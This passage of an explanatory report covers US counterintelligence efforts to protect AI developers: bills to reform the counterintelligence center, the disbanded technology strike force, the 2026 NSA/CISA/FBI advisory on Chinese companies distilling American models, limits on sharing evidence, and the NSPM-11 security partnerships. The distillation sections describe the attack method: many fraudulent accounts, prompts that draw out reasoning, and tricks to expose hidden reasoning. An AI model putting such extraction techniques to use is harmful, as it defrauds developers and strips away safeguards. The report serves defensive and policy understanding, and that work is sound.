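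A single agency can easily miss such a pattern. Suppose the FBI hears that a consultancy has approached an AI engineer in San Francisco, Air Force investigators hear of a similar approach in Boston, and an allied intelligence service knows that the consultancy's owner works for a foreign government. None of them alone has enough to warn the industry. An NCSC analyst who saw all three reports could write a warning, if the center still had an analyst assigned to the subject.

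Several former officials said allied intelligence services had begun to share less with the United States, mostly because they no longer knew whom to call. One said an acquaintance had tried to contact the FBI about a counterintelligence investigation and was told that the entire office was out patrolling the streets of Washington. That story is second-hand, but an AI company trying to report a suspicious approach could face the same problem.

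Most of these critics were anonymous, and many had spent their careers in the system that Gabbard was cutting. They conceded that some reforms could remove bureaucratic barriers. They were mostly making predictions, and two said the consequences might not appear right away. No one has publicly identified an AI company that missed a warning because of the cuts, but such a company would probably not know that it had missed one.

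### Merging the center into the FBI

In 2025, five Republican senators led by Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed breaking up much of ODNI. Their bill would have moved NCSC into the FBI's Counterintelligence Division within 180 days and capped ODNI at 650 full-time staff, according to ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances. The sponsors wanted to remove redundant offices and return work to the individual agencies.

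An AI company would benefit from having a single place to go. An employee who had read a bulletin about fake consultancies could report one to the organisation that wrote the bulletin, which could then investigate. FBI investigators could also tell the bulletins' writers about new methods while cases were still open, as long as they left out the details.

The disadvantage is that some companies don't want to call a law-enforcement agency. OpenAI's executives kept their 2023 breach from the FBI, and a startup that only wants advice about an investor may worry about setting off an investigation it can't control. The FBI might also give the center's general warnings less attention than its criminal cases. Schindler opposed the move because, he argued, the FBI lacked strategic focus and giving it more power would threaten civil liberties.

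### A stronger center under the intelligence director

Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, instead proposed creating a National Counterintelligence Center inside ODNI. His SECURE Act, which the committee put into its intelligence bill for fiscal year 2026, would have had the president appoint the center's director with the Senate's consent.

NCSC coordinates other agencies, but the House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) would have let this director order an intelligence agency to carry out a counterintelligence operation, or forbid it to start one without approval. Agencies would have had to open their counterintelligence files to the center on request, including details of investigations and operations, and notify it of planned arrests. The attorney general would still have decided whom to prosecute.

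The bill also required the director to conduct outreach to the private sector and set up a system for companies and the government to share information about suspected foreign intelligence threats. The national strategy had to include a plan for measuring whether it worked, which could have shown whether advice to companies helped.

These powers could matter when agencies disagree about whether to warn a company. If the NSA intercepted a message about an AI engineer paid by a foreign intelligence service, NCSC could currently ask for enough detail to warn the engineer's company, but it could not insist. The new director could see the intercept and the FBI's case file, weigh the risk to the source, and press for a warning.

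However, the director could decide not to warn the company. The bill did not require the center to alert a victim, and it emphasized offensive work, such as deceiving and exploiting foreign services. An officer doing that work might prefer to leave the engineer in place and feed the foreign service false documents, while the company continued to lose genuine ones.

Supporters of the bill thought the present system had no one in charge. Shawn Michaud, a former Army counterintelligence agent, said the bill put "a single empowered leader" at the center of American counterintelligence. The House Intelligence Committee collected his comment and others to promote the bill, so most of them agree with his. Sam Faddis, a former CIA officer quoted in the same collection, liked the aim but asked who would run the operations. He said the FBI did not know what it was doing in counterintelligence and the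 CIA had "lost its edge". If he is right, a director with new powers would still give orders to agencies that could not carry them out well.

### What became law, and the 2027 bills

Congress passed the 2026 intelligence act in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill and left NCSC in place. The center was still part of ODNI in September 2026, and committees in both chambers have since proposed new work for it, so neither the move to the FBI nor Crawford's replacement had taken effect. One section of the act requires agencies to remove certain Chinese applications from national security systems, which protects the government's computers but not those of AI developers.

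The two committees then turned to smaller changes for 2027. Cotton's committee kept several parts of his 2025 plan, such as abolishing minor ODNI offices, but did not list the transfer of NCSC among the bill's provisions. Crawford's House Intelligence Committee described its measures as "iterative progress" and said they include more training for counterintelligence staff and a larger role for NCSC in sharing threat information, particularly with state and local governments.

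The table compares the two plans of 2025 with the Senate committee's proposals for 2027.

| Proposal | Who would lead | Main powers | Help for an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, 2025 | The FBI | Its existing powers to investigate | Advice and investigation from one agency |
| House SECURE Act, 2025 | A new center in ODNI | Orders to intelligence agencies and access to their files | Outreach and a system for sharing threats |
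| Senate proposals for 2027 | NCSC and the FBI together | Mostly the powers they already have | Briefings and a two-way exchange of information |

The 2027 proposals for AI companies are the most specific of the three. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) says the committee had "repeatedly heard that a gap exists" in how the government engages leading AI firms on counterintelligence. The committee directed NCSC and the FBI to write a joint strategy for giving these firms threat intelligence and defensive briefings. It also directed the agencies to ask companies to voluntarily report foreign attempts to hack, copy or sabotage their systems, or to tamper with the data, software and computers they depend on. The committee favoured faster clearances for AI companies, or one-time access to classified information.

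This would bring the protection of AI developers closer to what the government has ordered for quantum computing. DiMolfetta noted that recent executive orders required the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect quantum research from foreign spies, while the White House had set up no equivalent counterintelligence framework for AI. The committee put its instruction in the report that accompanies the bill, not in the bill itself, so it is not binding law. Agencies usually follow such instructions, but this one has no deadline.

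The bill would create a three-year pilot at the NSA for sharing threats with frontier developers, and a counterintelligence office at the Commerce Department. Commerce decides which advanced chips and chipmaking tools companies may export, so it holds confidential information about who is buying what. A foreign service with a source inside the department could learn about an American firm's plans without spying on the firm directly. The new office could help prevent that, but the committee described it in a single sentence that did not mention advising companies. A similar office at the Treasury could matter to startups, because the Treasury leads the committee that reviews foreign investment.

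Another part of the bill would make economic espionage easier to prove by treating any business based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea as an instrument of a foreign government. Under that definition, Linwei Ding's plan to use Google's designs at his own company in China might have been enough to sustain the espionage counts on which Judge Chhabria acquitted him. The change would also remove much of the difference between spying for a government and stealing for a private business, so it would be harder to tell from a conviction who was behind a theft.

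The Senate committee approved its bill by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026 and sent it to the full Senate on August 5. The House committee approved its version in July. As of these latest recorded steps, the two chambers still had to agree on a single text before any of the proposals could become law.

### The strike force on stolen technology

While Congress debated who should prevent espionage, the administration disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a team that prosecuted people for it. The Justice and Commerce departments had set up the strike force in February 2023 to keep hostile governments from acquiring advanced American technology. It brought together the FBI, Homeland Security investigators and 14 federal prosecutors' offices in 12 metropolitan regions, according to the Justice Department's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike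 Force*.

The strike force's first five cases came in May 2023. *New DOJ Technology Protection Team Makes First Charges* (Ambrose, 2023) reported that two concerned exports to Russia, two trade secrets stolen to benefit China, and one Iranian weapons programs. By the end of 2024, the strike force had brought 25 criminal cases, according to the New York Times investigation that IANS summarised. They included the case against Ding. When the Justice Department announced the charges against him in March 2024, it said it had coordinated the case through the strike force.

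The Times cited six people who said the Trump administration had disbanded the group. A White House official responded that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology. The quoted statement included no examples, but the October 2026 sanctions on Ding's business network are one. In November 2026, the Justice Department also announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to guard against the misuse of advanced AI by foreign states, criminals and others. That goal only partly overlaps with stopping the theft of AI companies' secrets.

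Prosecutors can still charge people who steal trade secrets, because disbanding the strike force did not change the law. But companies lost a team that connected prosecutors with the Commerce Department's export specialists, who can help explain why a stolen chip design matters. It may take years to tell from the number of cases whether that loss was important, since more than three and a half years passed between the first upload and the verdict in Ding's case alone.

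## The September 2026 advisory on Chinese copying of American AI models

The strike force mostly pursued people who had taken files or shipped restricted goods. But a rival can gain some of a model's abilities without taking files, by paying for access to the model and training another one on its answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale. The agencies published the advisory, AA26-251A, on September 8, more than a year and a half after American AI companies began complaining about the practice.

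### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its small model to get better at algebra. It sends 50,000 problems to a stronger commercial model, the teacher, and asks for worked solutions. It discards solutions with wrong final answers and trains its own model, the student, on the rest. Training repeatedly adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to produce each next word of the teacher's solutions. Eventually, the student can write similar solutions to problems it has never seen.

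If each solution is 1,000 tokens long (tokens are the fragments of words that models process) and the teacher costs $10 per million tokens, the whole set costs $500. Paying mathematicians $20 a solution would cost $1 million.

An established model can also evaluate a newer model's answers, with the newer model learning from the scores, which is how Seetharaman and Arámburo described distillation for Reuters. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude, Anthropic's model, to grade answers against a set of criteria.

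A thief who copies a model's weights gets the entire model, including abilities he has never tested, while a distiller gets only what its questions bring out. The distiller also needs a decent model of its own to start from. The result depends too on how many answers it can collect and how much computing power it has, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded.

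Stealing weights might take only one intrusion, but a distiller has to keep sending requests, perhaps millions, through systems that the developer or its partners run. The developer therefore has a much better chance of noticing the distiller and can cut off its access.

### When developers allow it

Much distillation is routine. Frontier developers distill their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones for customers, and some openly let others build on their released models. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote in a July 2026 post that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). He also condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" aimed at American technology in the same post.

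The leading American developers generally forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train competing ones. Anthropic also does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A Chinese developer that wants to train on Claude's answers therefore has to hide its location. Distillers do this by spreading their requests over many false accounts and resellers, so that no single provider sees the whole campaign.

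An American startup that trained a competing model on a few thousand of Claude's answers would break the same rule, but it would not need to fake its location, and the NSA would probably not be interested.

A single request is rarely enough to identify a distiller. Anthropic published an approximation of a typical prompt, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give "complete and transparent reasoning". Many honest customers write similar prompts. Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability.

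### Who spoke, and when

Company staff appear to have noticed the copying first. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service the previous autumn, and believed they might be linked to DeepSeek. OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model that January, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026).

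| Date | Who spoke | What they said | Months since the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser | There was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models | 1 |
| February 12, 2026 | OpenAI, in a memo to the House China committee | DeepSeek was still doing it, with new methods of concealment | 13 |
| February 23, 2026 | Anthropic | Three Chinese companies had distilled Claude | 14 |
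| April 23, 2026 | Kratsios, in a memo to agency heads | Foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American models | 16 |
| July 2026 | The White House | Moonshot AI had copied Anthropic's Fable model | 19 |
| September 8, 2026 | The NSA, CISA and the FBI | Six Chinese companies had distilled four American companies' models | 20 |

Anthropic gave the most detailed figures. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in these attributions, which it based on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, and found that details of some Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior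 staff.

Google's figure was smaller, at 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026). Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, said in House testimony that xAI had also accused Chinese companies by April. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of the largest campaign yet against Claude. All these numbers come from the companies' own counts of traffic on their systems, which outsiders cannot check.

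Kratsios wrote in his April memo that the government "has information indicating" a deliberate campaign, according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*, which cites the Financial Times. *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that the administration planned to share intelligence with American companies and develop best practices with them. Fudan University noted in a commentary on the memo that Kratsios also proposed exploring ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. Uren doubted that the plan would have China's AI labs "shaking in their boots".

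The agencies said the copying had begun by late 2024. If it began between October and December, their advisory came 20 to 23 months later. The advisory also came about 19 months after OpenAI's first private complaints and almost seven months after OpenAI's memo to Congress.

The agencies may have warned companies privately much sooner. The April memo promised to share information with them, but the government has not published the dates of any briefings. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, since three agencies had to agree on a text that exposed no sources. But a published advisory is far too slow to interrupt a campaign that adapts as quickly as MiniMax's did. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

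### What the agencies alleged

The agencies say the six companies extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models. The table summarises the allegations against each company.

| Company | Period | American models | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Reasoning and specialised tasks, for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Coding and mathematics, for Kimi K2 and K3 |
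| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Coding and customer service, for Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning and coding, for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 versions | Coding and agents, for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude Opus, GPT-5.5 | Step-by-step reasoning |

Some of the advisory's dates seem inconsistent. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, among other models, to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those three models came out. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated both V3 and R1 during 2025. But they also wrote that this copying took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, and their list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025.

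Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download and build on for free, so nobody needs a false account to learn from it. These details suggest that the agencies combined records from several places without fully reconciling them, but they don't disprove the main allegation, which fits what Anthropic reported independently in February.

The advisory's boldest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for developing AI. The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale is weak evidence for it. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, so ten billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of that total.

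The copied answers can be more valuable than their volume suggests, however. Developers teach a model to reason in a later stage that uses much less data, and DeepSeek said one such stage for R1 used about 800,000 examples. Even the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek look substantial compared with that number. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers, but only the accused companies have the data to do it.

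The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of data acquired through distillation. DeepSeek had already said in the technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The agencies gave no cost estimate of their own, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) observed, so readers can't tell how far the figure falls below the total cost.

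### What Beijing knew

The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" but gave no separate confidence level for that judgment. ODNI's standards for formal intelligence assessments define "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent. If the agencies used the word in that sense, they saw a 20 to 45 percent chance that the government was unaware.

Awareness is also a much weaker charge than direction, since a ministry could learn about distillation from the newspapers. SecureWorld noted that the agencies presented the point as an inference and gave no direct evidence of state coordination. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* went a little further, summarising the agencies' view as that Beijing tacitly encouraged distillation but did not direct it.

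The difference would matter in court. Judge Chhabria acquitted Linwei Ding of economic espionage even though prosecutors had his written promise to help China. Prosecutors would have a weaker case if they could show only that officials in Beijing probably knew what a company was doing.

### The recommended defences

The agencies recommended that American AI companies detect suspicious use, alter the answers that suspected distillers receive, and share intelligence with one another. Detection means looking for patterns that ordinary customers rarely produce, such as a new account immediately using its full allowance or a subscription generating far more traffic than one person could.

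The advice on altering answers is more contentious. A provider would give a suspected distiller shallower reasoning or a different style of answer, without telling the account holder. The distiller might then spend weeks training on poor data, whereas if the provider closed the account, the distiller would know at once and open another. The agencies wanted providers to treat safety researchers and outside evaluators differently and tell them about any changes.

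Giving suspected distillers worse answers is fair only if the provider identifies them very accurately. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to distillers. If its detector catches 90 percent of the distillers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, it will flag 900 distillers and 9,990 innocent customers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) raised this objection and noted that those customers would get worse answers and have no way to know. A provider could wrongly flag fewer customers by waiting for several signs together, but it would then catch fewer distillers.

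The tactic may also fool fewer distillers than the agencies hope. The agencies reported that the Chinese companies already look for countermeasures by checking the quality of the answers they collect. Anthropic set itself a stricter aim in February, when it said it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers".

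### What AI developers learned from it

Much of the advisory must have been familiar to Anthropic. The agencies described MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, DeepSeek's prompts for drawing out step-by-step reasoning, and networks of tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic had published all three in February, when it also said it was already sharing technical indicators with "relevant authorities". In effect, the advisory officially endorsed some of the companies' own evidence.

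The advisory did name two companies, StepFun and Z.AI, that were not among the three Anthropic had named in February. The agencies also brought together information about activity against four competitors, none of which could see all of it in its own logs. Industry partners had told Anthropic about some activity on other platforms, but it would not normally know what a suspected distiller was asking GPT or Grok.

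The agencies also named the Chinese models that the answers had helped to train. A developer can see the answers it sends a customer but not what the customer does with them, so Anthropic had to infer their use by comparing the timing of MiniMax's requests with MiniMax's public product plans. The agencies might have learned how the answers were used from an intercepted message, but they might equally have made the same comparison. AI companies were least able to supply the judgment about Beijing's awareness, which is also the part for which the agencies showed the least evidence.

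Smaller firms probably learned more from the advisory. A cloud provider or a company that resells access to several models may never have looked for distillation, and the advisory listed the warning signs. CyberInsider and other trade publications relayed them to security staff who would not have read a memo to Congress.

### Whom else it served

Anyone may circulate the document. WaterISAC (2026), the water sector's centre for sharing security information, alerted water utilities to it two days later.

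American companies choosing an AI supplier had more reason to read the advisory. Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, for the Associated Press, that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was gaining users in the United States, partly because it was cheap. An official statement that Moonshot had trained the model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could put off some buyers, which would benefit Anthropic and its American rivals.

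The advisory gave the White House a public case for acting against Chinese companies. The agencies referred to Kratsios's April memo and to NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum, and SecureWorld saw the advisory as part of a wider policy campaign. The Next Web said that accusations tend to take this form shortly before officials discuss sanctions. Serving a policy does not make the advisory inaccurate, but the agencies had more than one audience when they chose which claims to emphasise.

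### How China and the companies replied

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. The Chinese government responded within a day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress in AI to its own technological strength. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, called the allegations a deliberate attack on the country's AI development. The embassy had dismissed the White House's April claims as "pure slander".

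DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge. During peer review of its R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by other AI systems. Their reply covered only one model and one American company, so it does not address most of what the agencies alleged a year later.

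### Espionage, theft or a broken contract

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described the practice more mildly than the agencies did. In testimony to a Senate committee in April, Toner (2026) said the American companies had judged the activity "a contractual violation" of their terms of service. She treated distillation as one example of AI misuse, a wider problem that providers already work to detect and prevent.

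This view has considerable merit. The distiller receives answers it paid for, and nobody breaks into a building, bribes an engineer, or takes the model's weights. If a restaurant's rival ordered every dish on the menu and worked out the recipes, few people would call it espionage, even if a sign on the door forbade it.

The comparison is weakest when the distiller obtains something the developer never sold. Several developers hide a model's full reasoning from customers, partly because it would be so useful for training. Someone who tricks the model into revealing that reasoning can less easily claim to be an ordinary customer. Using false identities and payment details may also be fraud, regardless of how the copying itself is described.

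Anthropic also argues that copying threatens national security. It says that copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using the originals to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that China could use the copies for military and surveillance purposes. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar point about safeguards. These are reasons to worry about who gains these abilities, but they would apply equally to a Chinese model built honestly, so they do not show that distillation is theft.

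Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it loses business to cheaper rivals and supports restrictions on chip exports to China, which it says distillation undermines. CyberScoop pointed out that American AI companies face lawsuits from authors, artists and publishers for training on copyrighted work. A defender of the companies can reply that a distiller has accepted terms that forbid distillation, while a developer that collects public web pages usually hasn't accepted terms that forbid collecting them. The plaintiffs would say that they never agreed to the use of their work.

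Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reported disagreement among the largest American companies in the industry over Chinese copying of American models. Many American businesses rely on freely available Chinese models.

The label given to distillation affects who has to deal with it. An American developer can close accounts for breach of contract, but it would struggle to enforce a court judgment against a company in Beijing. If the government treats distillation as a threat from a foreign power, it can use intelligence, diplomacy and sanctions, and counterintelligence agencies have a reason to be involved. The evidence published so far supports the label of covert copying by foreign competitors more firmly than that of state espionage, because there is only a hedged assessment that Beijing was aware of the campaigns.

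### How competitors share evidence

Distillers spread their requests around, so companies have good reason to share what they observe. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI labs and cloud providers, and industry partners' observations helped it identify some of the campaigns. The Frontier Model Forum also gives its members channels for exchanging security information. Its testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, cites the rise of distillation as a reason for concern. In that testimony, the Forum's representative considered those channels important enough to avoid lobbying for particular policies.

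The companies are direct competitors, so their lawyers have to consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts may treat an exchange of prices or business plans as evidence of such an agreement. Sharing technical warnings is much safer, and in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

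If Google notices 500 accounts that share a payment method and send nearly identical prompts, it could reasonably give Anthropic the network addresses and a description of the pattern. It should leave out what any customer pays. The two companies would also take a risk if they agreed not to sell to a particular reseller, because a joint refusal by competitors may be an illegal boycott. Each could instead look at the evidence and drop the reseller on its own.

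The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators for security purposes. But its definition of a threat excludes conduct that "solely involves" breaking consumer terms of service. The argument over what to call distillation therefore has legal consequences, because companies may fall outside the exemption when they discuss a campaign that only breaches those terms. They have a stronger claim to protection if the campaign also involves fraud or getting around security controls. The exclusion also may not cover breaches of business contracts, which may not count as consumer terms.

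The exemption has not been dependable either. The act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it several weeks later, but only for a short period. A company that wants to share evidence has to check whether the law is in force as well as whether it applies.

The agencies called for AI developers, cloud platforms and resellers to share information, but SecureWorld noted that they did not say who would organise this or what legal protection participants would have. The three-year NSA pilot in the Senate's intelligence bill could organise sharing among the frontier developers, but it would not automatically include the resellers, who handle much of the traffic.

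### After the advisory

The advisory immediately became a diplomatic matter because Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, were due to hold talks later in September. Chan reported that AI governance was likely to come up. Mao responded to the accusations partly by calling for the two countries to cooperate more on AI.

In October, the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network after a theft of files. To impose similar penalties for distillation, officials would have to decide whether six companies stole a product they had bought access to.

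## The 2026 offer of security partnerships with AI companies

In their September advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and the FBI urged AI companies to share evidence but did not say who would organise the exchange. President Trump had already given four senior officials a broader task in section 4(c) of NSPM-11, his memorandum of June 5, 2026, which ordered them to develop security partnerships with AI companies within 120 days, by October 3.

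The four officials were the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary), the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA, who was to work through the agency's AI Security Center. Trump gave distillation only as an example, although The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* described it as the explicit concern. The aim was to help secure "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies", which could also mean protecting them from thieves, disloyal employees and saboteurs.

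### What the partnerships could include

In the text the White House published, the officials "shall" develop partnerships, which "may" include any of six kinds of help. On a literal reading, the officials could have met the deadline with a single agreement to share information about hackers by email.

Companies have asked for threat intelligence more than any other kind of help. If the NSA intercepted a message about a consultancy paying an engineer at an AI developer, a partnership could mean that the analysts already had a contact there who held a security clearance. The agency that owned the intelligence would still decide how much to release.

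In a joint red-team exercise, people act as attackers to find weaknesses before real attackers do. An NSA team could try to reach a developer's model weights from an ordinary engineer's account. Developers already hire testers to do this, but the NSA's staff know more about the methods foreign services use. Trump called these "AI red-team exercises", so the teams might also try to trick the model into misbehaving.

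Anthropic has described people applying for jobs under false identities, a problem that help with personnel vetting could address. An agency could compare an applicant's papers with visa records, or recognise a past employer as a front company. But the agency's reasons for flagging an applicant might be classified. The developer would then have to decide whether to reject someone based on evidence it could not see and the applicant could not answer.

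Trump also offered joint research on security problems that companies cannot solve alone. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described five levels of protection. They concluded that the highest, which would stop most attacks by the most capable states, was not yet achievable and would require help from the national security community. One possible project is hardware that keeps weights encrypted while the model runs, so a technician with access to the machine could not copy them.

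The officials could also help protect data centers from intruders and hackers. The Energy Department has relevant experience, since it guards nuclear weapons laboratories and works with the companies that run the electricity grid.

The last item is technical support like that given to defence contractors. The NSA offers contractors free services, such as scans of their internet-facing systems and a filter that blocks connections to known malicious websites. A frontier developer probably has most of these tools already, so a startup would gain more, if officials counted its technology as cutting-edge.

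Only "willing" companies take part, and Trump set no penalty for refusing. He also provided no money, so the agencies depend on funds that Congress approves. Companies cannot sue to demand help. Trump told agencies to coordinate their dealings with companies "when practicable". Without coordination, a developer might get four separate requests to inspect the same data center.

### The NSA's larger role

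Biden's 2024 memorandum gave ODNI the main tasks for protecting AI companies from foreign spies. Trump kept the Director of National Intelligence involved and added the NSA's center by name, but did not name NCSC or the FBI. NCSC could still take part through ODNI, its parent office, and the FBI could do so under its existing powers.

The NSA is better suited to countering foreign hackers than insiders, because it can intercept foreign communications and study the hackers' tools. It was poorly placed to notice an engineer pasting Google's files into a notes app, or a recorder behind a television at OpenAI. A partnership that covered those risks would need the FBI, or the Defense Department's background investigators, as much as the NSA.

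Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, announced the AI Security Center in September 2023. According to TheBlaze's *NSA to launch AI Security Center to oversee development and integration*, it brought together the agency's AI security work inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies. In 2024 and 2025, the center and other American and allied agencies published guidance on deploying AI systems and protecting the data that goes into them.

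By November 2026 the NSA had renamed this center the Super Intelligence Security Center, after the president's preferred term for AI. The NSA web page *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes the center's mission as promoting secure AI in national security systems and the defence industry. A developer that sells only to the public falls outside that description, although the page also mentions defending "the Nation's SI" in collaboration with industry. The page does not list the center's partners.

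### Other channels for sharing

Before Trump took office, CISA had tried to set up a routine for AI companies to report attacks. Its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, from January 2025, followed two exercises in which officials and companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, practised responding to attacks on AI systems. The playbook listed the details a company should report, such as how the attacker got in and which systems were affected, and explained how CISA would pass them on, but reporting was voluntary.

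In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration recommended a new AI information sharing and analysis center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banks, utilities and other industries already have such centers, where members warn one another about attacks. The AI center was to serve critical infrastructure in general, so a power company that used AI might have had as much reason to join as an AI developer. The plan also recommended that defense and intelligence agencies help leading AI developers protect themselves from hackers and insiders. Section 4(c) made that recommendation an order with a deadline.

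Three days before signing NSPM-11, Trump issued an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that called for a clearinghouse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* compared the clearinghouse with the sharing center and described both as parts of a lasting system for government and industry to coordinate on AI-related cyber risks.

Of these channels, only the NSA's center is clearly operating. CISA's playbook describes a working method, but there is no public count of the AI companies that have used it. After Trump signed the June order, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy still described the clearinghouse as a proposal and the sharing center as a recommendation. It is unclear whether either has opened since.

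### The law that protects companies that share

A company that reports an attack may worry that its own records will end up in a lawsuit. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces that risk. Besides its antitrust exemption, the act protects companies from lawsuits for sharing cyber threat indicators in the ways it allows, and it exempts what they give the government from public-records requests.

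The act's protection from lawsuits is poorly suited to a partnership built around the NSA. A company that shares an indicator with the government generally gets that protection only if it uses the Department of Homeland Security's channel. A developer that sent the indicator straight to the NSA could lose the protection, though it would keep some of the act's other benefits.

The act may also have lapsed again. Congress's extension ran to September 30, 2026, three days before the deadline for the new partnerships, and there is no clear sign of a renewal since.

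### Whether officials met the October deadline

The White House and the four officials do not appear to have announced any partnership under section 4(c) by October 3 or in the next two months. They may have formed some privately. Trump did not tell them to publish the agreements, and a foreign intelligence service would like to know which companies the NSA was and was not advising.

In late August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was having "a lot of conversations" with AI developers, especially frontier companies, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not name the companies. He mainly discussed the NSA's wish to use their models, so the talks may have had little to do with protecting the companies from spies.

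On October 4, the day after the deadline, Trump announced a White House AI task force, which he called the Super Intelligence Force. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that it would coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, critical infrastructure organisations and civil society groups. Geller pointed out that CISA had no visible part in the task force, although the agency had written the playbook for taking reports from AI companies.

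*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, co-leads the task force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The commission enforces competition law, so its chairman could reassure rival companies that fear sharing evidence will look like collusion. But the commission also investigates companies for mistreating consumers, which could make companies more guarded with the task force.

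Some agreements between AI companies and the government are public, but they cover model testing rather than protection from spies. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release. The tests are meant to show whether a model could endanger national security, and they would not detect an employee copying the model's weights.

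### The dispute with Anthropic

A company that accepts the NSA's protection must let the agency learn about its weaknesses. Under the June 2 executive order, the NSA also evaluates how useful AI models would be to hackers. The agency's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and their developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

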